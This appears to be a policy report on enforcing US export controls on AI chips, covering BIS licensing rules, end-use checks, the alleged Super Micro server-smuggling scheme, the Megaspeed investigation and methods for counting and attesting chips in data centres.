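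The November 2026 rule is meant to stop this. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the factory provisions, alongside the rule's measures against renting and smuggling, as a way to stop Chinese companies from having their own designs made abroad. The transistor count no longer helps if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil or a country to which AI chips already needed a licence. Such a designer generally has to be approved or authorised itself. BIS says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

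Approved and authorised chip designers offer quite different levels of assurance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of approved designers, which it considers a low diversion risk, according to JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*. Authorised status is a provisional substitute that depends largely on where the designer has its headquarters. Taiwan and many American allies qualify, but Holland & Knight point out that Israel does not, so Israeli designers without approval face immediate disruption. An April 2026 rule gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). After that date, applicants can count as authorised for 180 days.

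Because BIS has not vetted authorised designers in the same way, factories must make extra technical and know-your-customer checks on these designers and report to BIS. PolicyRisk's *Government Makes Computer Chip Exports Even More Bureaucratic Nightmare* says the reports are quarterly and that the first was due in May 2025. These reports would help BIS decide which factories and designers to visit.

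National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a designer is neither approved nor authorised, the factory or packager now needs a licence to transfer the designer's AI chips anywhere in the world. BIS also says that an older restriction on supplying chips "for" a Chinese company covers purchases on that company's behalf, so a factory that knows who the real buyer is can't consider only the intermediary.

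These rules would have made the Sophgo order much harder to place, because a company with its headquarters in China can't become an authorised designer. A front company in Germany with a hidden Chinese owner would be a better test of the rules. It could claim authorised status, and the factory would have to find the owner through company registers, bank records and whatever the designer chose to disclose. BIS could help by sending officers to the designer's offices to see whether any engineers work there.

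The rules have also made factories cautious about legitimate orders. In November, TSMC was reportedly holding shipments to Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checked whether they complied. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) traces this to a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had not confirmed. An unnamed source complained that the rule affects phone processors and chips for self-driving cars as well as data centre chips. If the delays are widespread, BIS will face pressure to accept attestations quickly, which it can't safely do without checking some of them. The details may still change, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

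### Testing chips before they go to China

BIS's January 2026 rule on licences for China requires a third-party laboratory in the United States to physically check some chips and confirm their specifications before export. The rule covers chips no more powerful than Nvidia's H200 or AMD's MI325X, which must have a TPP below 21,000 and meet a separate limit on memory speed. According to Mondaq (2026), the exporter must declare the chip's TPP, memory capacity and bandwidth, the speed of its connections to other chips, and its peak power use.

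The law firm Pillsbury explains that the laboratory must meet requirements on qualifications and conflicts of interest, and that no company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country may control it. The laboratory chooses a representative sample from each batch, so the exporter can't hand over a few hand-picked chips. But the exporter has to certify that the testing will happen, and presumably chooses and pays the laboratory. It would be better for BIS to assign the laboratory from a list.

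The test shows whether a batch performs as the exporter says. This adds little for the H200, because its performance is well known after years of use by customers. It would matter more for a new, deliberately slowed version, since a seller could attract Chinese buyers by leaving it faster than declared. The laboratory can't establish who will use the chips or whether they will stay with the buyer named on the licence.

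Bringing the chips to the United States may be more useful than the test itself. Most come from Taiwan, and exporters would otherwise have no reason to send them through the United States on the way to China. The detour makes them subject to a 25% tariff that President Trump imposed in January 2026 on imports of these chips for customers outside the United States. It also lets American customs officers inspect them. BIS could record every serial number as the chips left, so officers who later visited the Chinese buyer would know which chips to look for.

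There is little public evidence of how the testing has worked in practice. No laboratory appears to have published results, and American law generally keeps licence applications confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many batches the laboratories have tested or whether any have failed.

The January rule also depends on figures that a laboratory can't check. Exporters may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many chips of a given model as they ship to American customers for use in the United States, according to the Federal Register (2026). They must also certify that production for China won't reduce the factory capacity available to American buyers. Evidence of compliance currently comes largely from the exporters' own records. Inspectors could use a factory's monthly log of wafers started for each design to check whether work for American customers had fallen as orders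 for China rose. They could also compare reported sales with the packaging plants' totals. If an exporter reported selling 400,000 H200s in the United States and 200,000 in China, but the plants had only ever shipped 500,000, at least one of its figures would be false.

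## Checking servers after sale: company audits and government visits

A chip can leave the packaging plant with accurate paperwork and still go missing after a server maker sells it. To look for it, the seller can send auditors to the buyer's premises, and BIS can send an export control officer to do an end-use check. In the Super Micro case, auditors and an officer visited the same buyer, and prosecutors say smugglers set out some of the same fake servers each time.

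### How an end-use check works

BIS splits the work between export compliance specialists, who choose which buyers to check, and export control officers, who visit them. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), a report by the department's internal watchdog, sets out the procedure:

1. A specialist searches shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments and buyers, then submits a proposed check for approval.
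2. BIS tells the foreign government, the company or both that a check is coming, and the officer arranges the visit with the local US embassy.
3. The officer visits the buyer, looks for the goods, asks how the buyer uses them and collects evidence.
4. The officer writes a trip report and recommends a rating. The specialist enters the results in BIS's case system, and a supervisor decides the final rating.
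5. If the result was bad, the specialist starts the follow-up.

| Rating | What it means | What BIS staff should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer is using the goods as the licence and the rules allow | Nothing |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of a violation, such as diversion to somebody else | Add the buyer to an internal watch list and open an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not finish the check, for example because the buyer refused access or could not account for the goods | Add the buyer to the watch list and consider it for the public Unverified List |

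The second step gives a smuggler time to prepare. BIS has to give some warning in a country that must consent to the visit, but it could ask for consent to a visit in a given week and name the address only on the day. New START's inspectors similarly named the base they would inspect only after landing.

BIS uses the watch list to give licence applications extra scrutiny, so the list does little about buyers whose purchases need no licence. Until November 2026, that included most buyers of AI servers in Southeast Asia. A favourable rating also closes the case, so a smuggler who deceives the officer faces no further scrutiny from that check.

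BIS recorded 2,988 end-use checks between October 2021 and September 2023. Of these, 676 mainly concerned goods that might reach Russia or Belarus, often through a third country. Most AI chips smuggled into China also go through third countries. BIS rated 544 of the 676 checks favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified, meaning the officer couldn't finish the check. It told the inspector general that the checks were effective because almost 20% were unfavourable or unverified, but officers found signs of a violation in fewer than 6%.

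### Checks that nobody made or closed

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) covers post-shipment verifications in China, the end-use checks that BIS makes after delivery. BIS approved 642 of them for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, when American companies made 9.35 million exports there, or about one verification for every 14,600 exports.

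This ratio sounds worse than it is and can't show how well BIS covered the goods that matter, because the 9.35 million exports include everything that American companies sold to China and Hong Kong, and only a small part of that was controlled chips. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the May audit because most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and some, such as farm products, don't need a national security check. The yearly totals are more informative. They rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, when BIS began to penalise buyers whose governments blocked checks, then fell to 174.

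Of the 642 checks, the inspector general found 99 still open in the case system, including 23 that had never taken place. The goods in those 23 cases were worth only about $1.75 million, though BIS had their descriptions removed from the public version of the report. The other 76 were open mainly because specialists had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor. They are supposed to do this within 10 days of hearing from the officer, or 5 if the result is bad. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year.

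The delays meant that some suspicious buyers escaped extra scrutiny. In five cases the specialists failed to open an investigative lead, and in 13 they failed to put Chinese companies on the watch list. BIS's managers learned about these problems from the auditors. BIS's software can't flag overdue checks, so a supervisor has to look up each case by hand.

BIS accepted the recommendations but disputed the conclusion that it had not done enough to enforce controls on China, because end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. That objection is partly fair, but the failures happened in BIS's own offices, and a simple list of overdue checks would have prevented many of them. Sending more officers abroad won't help unless someone reads their reports.

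Smugglers generally export AI servers legally to another country before sending them on to China, so even perfect records for China would not have revealed the main smuggling route. BIS needs to find the servers in places like Malaysia and Singapore.

### How BIS chooses whom to visit

The May audit was about Russia and Belarus, but the weaknesses it describes would also affect checks on AI chips, since BIS used the same procedure. The inspector general's staff interviewed all eight specialists who had selected the checks. Most did not mention using BIS's targeting guidelines, and one was not familiar with them. One specialist looked for suspicious shipments over the previous 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. None had done a risk assessment. They searched millions of shipping records manually and with spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a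 needle in a haystack".

The records of finished checks were also poor. The auditors examined 157 and found that 111 lacked shipping papers or other evidence in the case system. Specialists later produced documents for 79 of those but couldn't find anything for seven, not even the officer's trip report. Supervisors sometimes decided the final rating without seeing the photographs or emails the officer had collected. This is a serious problem when the photographs might show a replica that someone who knows more about hardware would recognise.

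Bad results did not always lead to action. Specialists did not open an investigative lead for 7 of the 38 unfavourable checks. They did not add 15 of the 94 unverified buyers to the watch list, and they added another 19 only after the auditors asked. They added one buyer nearly two years after BIS closed the check. In another case, a company had ignored BIS's request and had no office in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to receive the goods. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, and supervisors blamed staff turnover. The inspector general had reported some of the same problems in 2020.

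BIS replied that it had few staff. In the two years the auditors examined, it had 11 export control officers and one analyst, posted in ten places, plus two agents who travelled from the United States. The number had apparently not grown by the congressional hearing of February 2026, although, according to the audit, Congress has provided money to hire more. If the 11 officers had made all 2,988 checks, each would have made two to three a week. At that pace, an officer has time to look at a machine and its label but not to spend days opening boxes.

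The inspector general asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, saying that an arbitrary target would encourage officers to rush. The inspector general replied that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual plan. BIS's concern about counting visits is reasonable, because officers can meet a quota by visiting small, cooperative buyers. BIS would do better to publish the share of exported computing power, measured in TPP, that officers had checked within a year of delivery. Under that measure, one visit to the buyer in the Super Micro case would have counted for far more than all 23 missed checks in China, which covered goods worth less than a thousandth of that buyer's purchases.

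### The Super Micro case

Super Micro, a Californian server maker, accounts for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Bloomberg data in Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the company: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed business in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty. Liaw denies the charges, and the account that follows is what prosecutors allege.

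According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call "Company-1" ordered the servers from Super Micro as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States and sent them through its own facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers this way in 2024 and 2025.

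The sales to Southeast Asia did not need a licence at the time, so BIS had no application to review and no occasion to make a pre-license check before the servers left. Only Super Micro's employees routinely asked where the servers were going, and the company was earning money from the orders.

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, says that Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as purchases by one buyer, Company-1, grew. Liaw and Chang then allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for all the servers it was buying. He is also said to have worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could see, and to have arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

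In January 2025 the government announced that it would require licences for Southeast Asia from mid-May, under the AI Diffusion Rule, which it later dropped. Liaw allegedly wrote to an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" The Department of Justice alleges that the conspirators diverted at least $510 million worth of servers to China between late April and mid-May, a fifth of the two-year total.

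Super Micro audited the buyer in August 2025. By then the real servers had gone to China, and the auditors saw replicas that didn't work. Prosecutors say the conspirators used thousands of these dummies during the scheme, and have published photographs of some in a rented warehouse during the August audit.

The Commerce Department arranged its own post-shipment verification for December 2025. Before the officer came, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, stuck them on the dummies and their boxes, and repacked everything. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Sun made false statements to the officer during the inspection, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

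It isn't clear whether the officer believed him. The Justice Department has said only that the dummies were an "attempt" to pass the inspection, and it has not explained what first led investigators to the scheme. The visit could have been useful either way, because lying to a federal officer is a crime, and a suspect who lies during an inspection may give prosecutors evidence they would not otherwise have.

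### What the company says, and where the case stands

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. On the day they announced the case, the company put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its contract with Sun, saying that their alleged conduct broke its policies. A few days later, its chief executive wrote in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) that the company appeared to be a victim of schemes that had deceived both its compliance team and federal authorities.

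In April two independent directors began investigating the affair and the company's export compliance, with help from a law firm and forensic accountants. The company also appointed a new acting head of compliance, who had worked on export licensing at Intel and Teledyne, as the National Law Review notes. In August 2026 it said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). That statement does not cover Liaw, who was a senior leader until his arrest. Even if no remaining executive knew, the company's controls had allowed two people with an interest in the sales to bypass its compliance team.

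According to the indictment, the compliance staff were suspicious enough to stop shipments, but they couldn't keep them stopped. If that is right, a commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) was a little unfair to them in saying that the compliance function had apparently failed to detect the scheme.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiracy: to break export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. His plea makes it much harder to argue that there was no scheme, but it doesn't prove what Liaw or Chang did. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай* reported in April that the judge had set a court date of 2 November. The lifted holds, false leases and friendly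 auditor remain allegations until a court rules on them.

### What an auditor inside a server maker should compare

An auditor who works inside a server maker can see records that a visiting BIS officer can't, including the buyer's whole order history, the compliance team's notes and every repair request. The auditor can make most of the useful comparisons without travelling abroad.

| Record | Compare it with | Could this have exposed the alleged fraud? |
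|---|---|---|
| Orders | The buyer's size, finances and customers | It should have raised suspicion, but fast growth alone proves nothing |
| Leases | The landlord's own records and a visit to the building | Yes, if the auditor contacted the landlord without going through the buyer |
| Electrical capacity | The power company's records of the connection and monthly use | Yes, and before most of the servers had shipped |
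| Freight | Goods leaving the buyer's warehouse, by weight and number of boxes | Yes, if the sales contract gave access to the logistics firm's records |
| Serial numbers | The maker's production records and the number stored inside the machine | Labels alone would not have, because the dummies could carry genuine ones |
| Repairs | The number of faults to expect from that many working servers | Probably, though slowly |
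| Shipment holds | Who lifted each hold, and on what evidence | Yes, if the auditor could report to someone other than the executives who lifted it |

The orders were unusual. The Wire China (2026) calculates that one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025 came from the alleged front company. Super Micro's revenue from the buyer was $99.7 million in one quarter of 2024, according to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*, and the following spring the buyer took servers worth five times as much in about three weeks. But cloud companies were growing very fast in those years, and an honest buyer would also have wanted its servers before a new licence rule took effect, so an auditor needed a test that only an honest buyer could pass.

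An auditor can check whether a site has enough electricity for the servers it is supposed to hold. A server with eight H100 chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts and costs roughly $350,000. At that price, a $2.5 billion order would buy about 7,000 servers, which would need some 70 megawatts before cooling. Only a large data centre has a connection of that size, and an ordinary warehouse's is far smaller. A buyer could use false leases to show floor space, but would still need a power company to confirm that it delivers 70 megawatts to the address.

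The buyer might have answered that its building was still waiting for power. This excuse is common and often true, since many data centres wait years for a connection. The seller can respond by delivering only as many servers as the confirmed power supply can run. If Company-1 had shown it had 5 megawatts available, Super Micro could have sent it 500 servers, worth about $175 million, and held the rest until those were working. An honest buyer would lose little, because chips that sit in boxes quickly lose value.

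This comparison would probably have exposed the alleged fraud earliest. The auditor would have to get the figures directly from the power company, with the buyer's permission, because a buyer who forged a lease could also forge an electricity bill. A cleverer smuggler might also rent space in a real data centre and claim another tenant's power use as its own. Someone would then have to visit to check that the servers were there.

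Freight records are the next best check. An eight-chip server weighs around 130 kilograms, so 7,000 of them weigh about 900 tonnes. The conspirators could send them to China in unmarked boxes, but they still needed trucks, aircraft or ships to move them. A logistics firm that had repacked thousands of servers for onward shipment would have had records of the work. Super Micro had no government authority to demand those records, so it would have needed a clause in the sales contract that let its auditors question the buyer's shippers.

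At the warehouse, choosing which servers to inspect mattered more than counting them. If nine in ten were dummies and an auditor picked three at random, the chance that all three were genuine would be one in a thousand. The auditor would then have to open the three servers and switch them on, because a replica that looks right from outside can't run a program or report the identity number stored in a real chip. A "friendly" auditor could make the inspection useless by letting the buyer choose the three.

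The record of shipment holds may be the most neglected of these. Prosecutors describe a compliance team that raised concerns and was then overruled or bypassed. BIS could require server makers to report every hold on a large AI order, who lifted it, and what evidence they relied on. A BIS specialist would have found such a list far more useful than millions of shipping records. If BIS had received Super Micro's list early in 2025, it could have asked to visit Company-1 before the $510 million rush instead of seven months after it.

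The reports might lead compliance staff to place fewer holds, since each hold would attract the government's attention, and executives might discourage holds for the same reason. BIS could reduce this problem by counting a prompt report in the company's favour when it decides on penalties, and by comparing how often different server makers place holds. A company that sold billions of dollars' worth of AI servers without ever stopping a shipment should be among the first that BIS visits.

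The November 2026 rule closes part of the gap that the alleged scheme used, because a buyer like Company-1 would now generally need a licence. BIS can therefore ask for power records and leases before a shipment leaves, and visit the site if those documents look wrong. But its few officers will also have many more buyers to consider, so they will still depend on what the server makers' staff find.

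### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud provider where Nvidia counted far fewer chips than import records suggested, shows what can happen after a visit. On 17 November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published a joint statement on their investigation. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* recounts the sequence of events described in the statement.

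Commerce began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring found signs of possible chip diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS made its joint visit with Singaporean officers. The Justice Department then took over the investigation. The statement cites charges against 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations, but none against anyone at Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

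So BIS took about a year, and possibly longer, to get from its first suspicions to a visit. The delay may have been useful, because investigators who arrive with sales records can ask much better questions than those who have only a tip. Most of the criticism concerns what BIS did, or failed to do, next.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick two days before the statement appeared. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that she accused his department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated national security warnings. She also cited reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, and said that Commerce had not blocked this route.

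The second complaint is mostly about the rules. They generally allowed such rentals at the time, so an inspector who found one would have had nothing to report. The first complaint is about enforcement and is harder to answer. BIS never put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to list the company for months and that the decision belonged to Commerce, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a strongly critical article in a conservative outlet.

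The joint statement doesn't explain the delay. Investigators sometimes avoid public action so that a suspect won't destroy evidence, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce did pause its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request. But secrecy was a weak reason for delay after June 2025, because American agents had already entered Megaspeed's offices and questioned its chief executive, so the company knew it was under suspicion.

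Nvidia's ban was an inadequate substitute, because it worked only if the server makers that buy Nvidia's chips also followed it. Chris McGuire, a China technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia banned it. He has also asked whether the ban covered two subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. RedState notes that the joint statement addresses neither point.

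Nvidia's own account has been more favourable to its customer. In October 2025 the company said publicly that its staff had visited several Megaspeed sites and that it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted its products. This doesn't necessarily contradict the ban of four months earlier, since a company might stop selling to a customer simply because the government is investigating that customer. But the public statement gave outsiders a much more reassuring picture than Nvidia's sales staff had. In August 2025, after the investigators had declined a meeting, Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, wrote to them that a senior Commerce official had led him to believe Nvidia could speak to them. Commerce maintains that its agents followed procedure. Nvidia has since begun an independent investigation into the national security concerns raised in news reports.

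The agents had good reason to be careful about that meeting. Nvidia could help them read sales records and identify hardware, but it was also the seller whose records they were examining. They could have taken its data and technical advice in writing without discussing where the inquiry was heading.

Singapore has complaints as well. RedState reported, citing two people familiar with the case, that Singapore's authorities had asked for American help in tracing server shipments and received little. If this is true, it could make future visits harder to arrange. Singapore provided the legal authority for the June 2025 visit, and it would have less reason to help BIS again if it gets little help in return.

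BIS could have issued a temporary denial order, which bars exports to a company for up to 180 days and can be renewed, instead of waiting for a long criminal investigation to finish. The order would have stopped all American sellers, including the server makers, from supplying the company while investigators worked out where the chips had gone. Such an order can badly damage an innocent cloud provider, so BIS has to show that it is needed to prevent an imminent violation. A gap of tens of thousands of chips between import records and a physical count might well have met that standard, but only if whoever did the count reported it to BIS promptly.

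## Counting and identifying chips in a data centre

Nvidia's count at Megaspeed showed a gap of about 50,000 chips, while visitors in the Super Micro case allegedly looked at rows of dummies. Whether a data-centre visit reveals missing chips depends on how the inspectors choose the machines and what they do with them. Suppose an operator has declared 10,000 servers with eight AI chips each, for a total of 80,000.

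### The visit, step by step

Inspectors start with the operator's inventory, which should list each server's position in the building, its serial number and those of its chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that inspectors also get the export licence, a map of the racks and the logs of arriving shipments. The operator should name in advance the staff who will accompany the inspectors, because one of the Super Micro defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

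BIS can't compile this inventory from its own files. Licence applications and export filings show what a buyer has received over the years, not what is in the building today. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't cover inventory logs, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending the rules to include them. If operators had to file an inventory every quarter, BIS also wouldn't have to alert them to a visit by requesting one just beforehand. Without an inventory, inspectors can still catch a gross fraud, such as a claim that 10,000 servers are in a building with room for 500.

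On arrival, the inspectors walk through the halls and count the servers. Counting reveals empty racks but not replicas, so they also draw a random sample to examine closely. The IAEA's statistical manual covers drawing the sample on site with a printed table of random numbers, a pocket calculator or a computer. Any of these will do if the operator can't predict or influence the draw.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors select chips by their unique identifiers and that the operator then give them access. The inspectors should go to the rack themselves, because an operator who fetches a server could substitute a different one. They should also draw the sample in small batches, because an operator given the whole list on the first morning could move genuine servers into the selected racks overnight. To find undeclared machines, they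 should also pick some positions on the floor and look those up in the inventory.

The inspectors then open each selected server, look for signs that somebody has moved its labels, count the chips and switch it on. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, taking 294 servers out of service for half an hour each would cost the operator about $3,500 in lost rent. The interruption could matter more, because a training job may run on thousands of chips and stall when one server drops out. Operators already move work off a server before repairing it, and could do the same for an inspection while an inspector stood beside the rack.

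### Reading a chip's electronic identity

A label is easy to copy, but an advanced AI chip also holds a secret cryptographic key that no other chip has. In a procedure called attestation, the inspector's computer sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. An empty box with a genuine sticker would fail this check, and so would a recording of an old answer, because the number changes each time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for a quick screen and attestation of a working chip for confirmation.

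A more ambitious cheat could put a small computer in a dummy server and have it forward the inspector's question to the real chip in China. The inspector can prevent this by unplugging the server from the network before the test and checking it for a hidden radio link.

Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, performs attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also runs on older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but without attestation. Inspectors would need other software to attest those chips, which are among the most widely smuggled.

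A thief might also extract the chip's key with laboratory tools such as focused ion beams, and a decoy could then use the key to impersonate the chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its security features to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip.

One proposal is to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences. A program makes a chip's many processing units race repeatedly to add one to a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter varies from chip to chip, so it works as a fingerprint. Changing the program's starting number, or seed, changes the fingerprint, which stops a cheat from replaying an old one. In a test on 24 rented H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time.

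The test was small, and Tee and Happel have not shown that fingerprints survive shipping, ageing or changes in temperature, or that nobody can simulate them. They designed the method for checking chips remotely, but it may suit a visiting inspector better. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a cheat who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds. That is enough time for a signal to travel through optical fibre to a chip about 2,900 km away and back, so the distant chip could answer in place of the one being checked. A visiting inspector can prevent this by disconnecting the server from the network.

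### Power, seals and cameras

Comparing a site's power supply with its declared number of servers, as an auditor could have done in the Super Micro case, reveals only large shortfalls. A site declaring 10,000 servers would need about 100 megawatts before cooling, so a 30-megawatt connection would show that it could not run them all. But 100 missing servers would reduce demand by only 1 megawatt, and a data centre's consumption can vary by more than that as customers start and finish jobs.

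Power readings are more informative for a single rack. The inspector can run a demanding program on the chosen server and check that the rack's meter rises by about 10 kilowatts. A dummy with an electric heater inside could produce the same rise, so this test can supplement attestation but not replace it.

Inspectors want the chips they counted to stay in place after they leave. Wasil and colleagues cite the IAEA's tamper-evident seals as a precedent. A seal works well on a crate of spare servers or a rarely used exit, but less well on a running server, because technicians have to open it to replace failed parts. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 80,000 chips would replace about 360 a year, or roughly one a day, and inspectors would soon stop treating a broken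 seal as suspicious.

Cameras at the doors and loading docks are a better way to watch working halls. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who covers one is recorded by the other. Each should also hold its own cryptographic key, to prove where the footage came from. They mention a laser system from nuclear inspection that detects anything crossing a boundary around guarded items. The operator would log each chip replacement and keep the failed chip for the next visit, when inspectors would check the logs against the recordings and the returned parts.

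### How many servers to check

Inspectors can't open 10,000 servers, but they can work out how many to open for a given chance of catching a fraud. Let N be the number of servers declared, D the number missing, and β the chance of missing the fraud that the inspectorate is willing to accept. A server counts as missing if the genuine one isn't there, even if a replica has taken its place. The number to check, n, is:

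**n ≈ (N − (D − 1)/2) × (1 − β^(1/D))**

The formula comes from the probability that the sample includes none of the D missing servers. The first is left out with probability 1 − n/N. If it is, the second is left out with probability 1 − n/(N − 1), and so on for all D. Replacing the slightly different denominators with their average, N − (D − 1)/2, and multiplying the probabilities gives a chance of about (1 − n/(N − (D − 1)/2))^D of overlooking them all. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

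The IAEA also uses an approximation to calculate its sample sizes. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that, in the cases relevant to nuclear inspection, the approximate sample size was either the same as the exact one or up to three items larger, so the approximation adds very little work for inspectors.

With β at 5%, which means a 95% chance of finding at least one missing server, the formula gives these results:

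| Servers declared | Servers missing | Chips missing | Servers to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 4,000 | 59 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 800 | 294 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 80 | 2,588 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 800 | 29 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 298 |

Inspectors could sensibly aim to detect 100 missing servers, because these would hold 800 chips, slightly more than the November 2026 rule's rental threshold of about 750 H100s. If each server took a pair of inspectors 20 minutes, four pairs could check 294 servers in about three days.

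The number of checks needed to find a given percentage shortfall barely grows with the size of a data centre. Finding a 1% shortfall takes 294 checks at a site with 10,000 servers and 298 at one with 100,000. But 1% of the larger site's servers hold 8,000 chips, so an inspectorate that wants to detect the same number of missing chips at both sites has to check more servers at the larger one.

Small thefts are much harder to detect. With 294 checks, inspectors would have about a 26% chance of noticing that 10 servers were missing. If they visited four times a year and drew a new sample each time, the chance would rise to about 70%. A smuggler who wanted thousands of chips would have to run a much higher risk of detection or spread the theft over many sites.

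### When the inspector can't recognise a replica

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every missing server they select. Suppose each check of a replica has only a 50% chance of exposing it, perhaps because the inspectors look inside but don't switch it on. With 100 servers missing, 294 checks would succeed about 77% of the time instead of 95%. Reaching 95% would take about 590 checks.

Veterinarians have the same problem when they use an imperfect test on a herd. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method that allows for both sick animals that test negative and healthy ones that test positive. Data centre inspections can also produce false positives, because some genuine servers are broken at any given time. If 2% would not start, about six in a sample of 294 would fail for this reason. An inspector should move the chips from such a server into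 a working machine and test them there before reporting anything.

The figure of 77% also assumes that the checks are independent, which is optimistic. Replicas from one workshop probably look alike, so an inspector who is fooled by the first is likely to be fooled by the rest. If there were a 50% chance that the inspectors knew how to spot this kind of replica, their chance of success would be about 48%, and further checks could never raise it above 50%. Inspectors who had no chance of recognising the replicas could approve the site even after opening all 10,000 servers.

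BIS would therefore do better to spend any additional money on attestation equipment and training than on a larger sample. It could also test its inspectors by hiding a few replicas, with the operator's help, and counting how many they find. The calculation could then use this measured recognition rate.

### Video calls and chips by courier

Avellar and Grunewald compare visits with several ways of checking a chip's location remotely. They chose methods that could be introduced within about a year, and rated each by how hard it would be to evade.

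| Method | Their rating | Main cost | How a cheat might beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site visit | High | Travel and skilled labour | Staged replicas, or moving chips before the inspectors arrive |
| Fixed cameras or a guided video tour | Medium | Cameras and staff time | Fake footage, or a staged room |
| Sending selected chips to an American office | High | Secure storage and trained staff abroad | Bringing a few chips back in time |
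| Timing a chip's replies over the internet | High | Software and a network of reference servers | Stolen keys, fast private cables, or never connecting the chip |

The ratings are judgements, and Avellar and Grunewald did not test the methods. Some look generous.

On a guided video tour, the operator's staff carry a camera through the building and follow the auditor's instructions, such as holding up a code, going to a certain rack or opening a server. Unpredictable requests make it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated video. But the auditor can't pick up a chip, and the operator's staff control everything outside the camera's view. Asking the server to sign a random number during the call would help, though someone could relay the request to a server elsewhere without the auditor knowing. Video is best for following up a recent visit, when the auditor already knows what the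 halls should look like.

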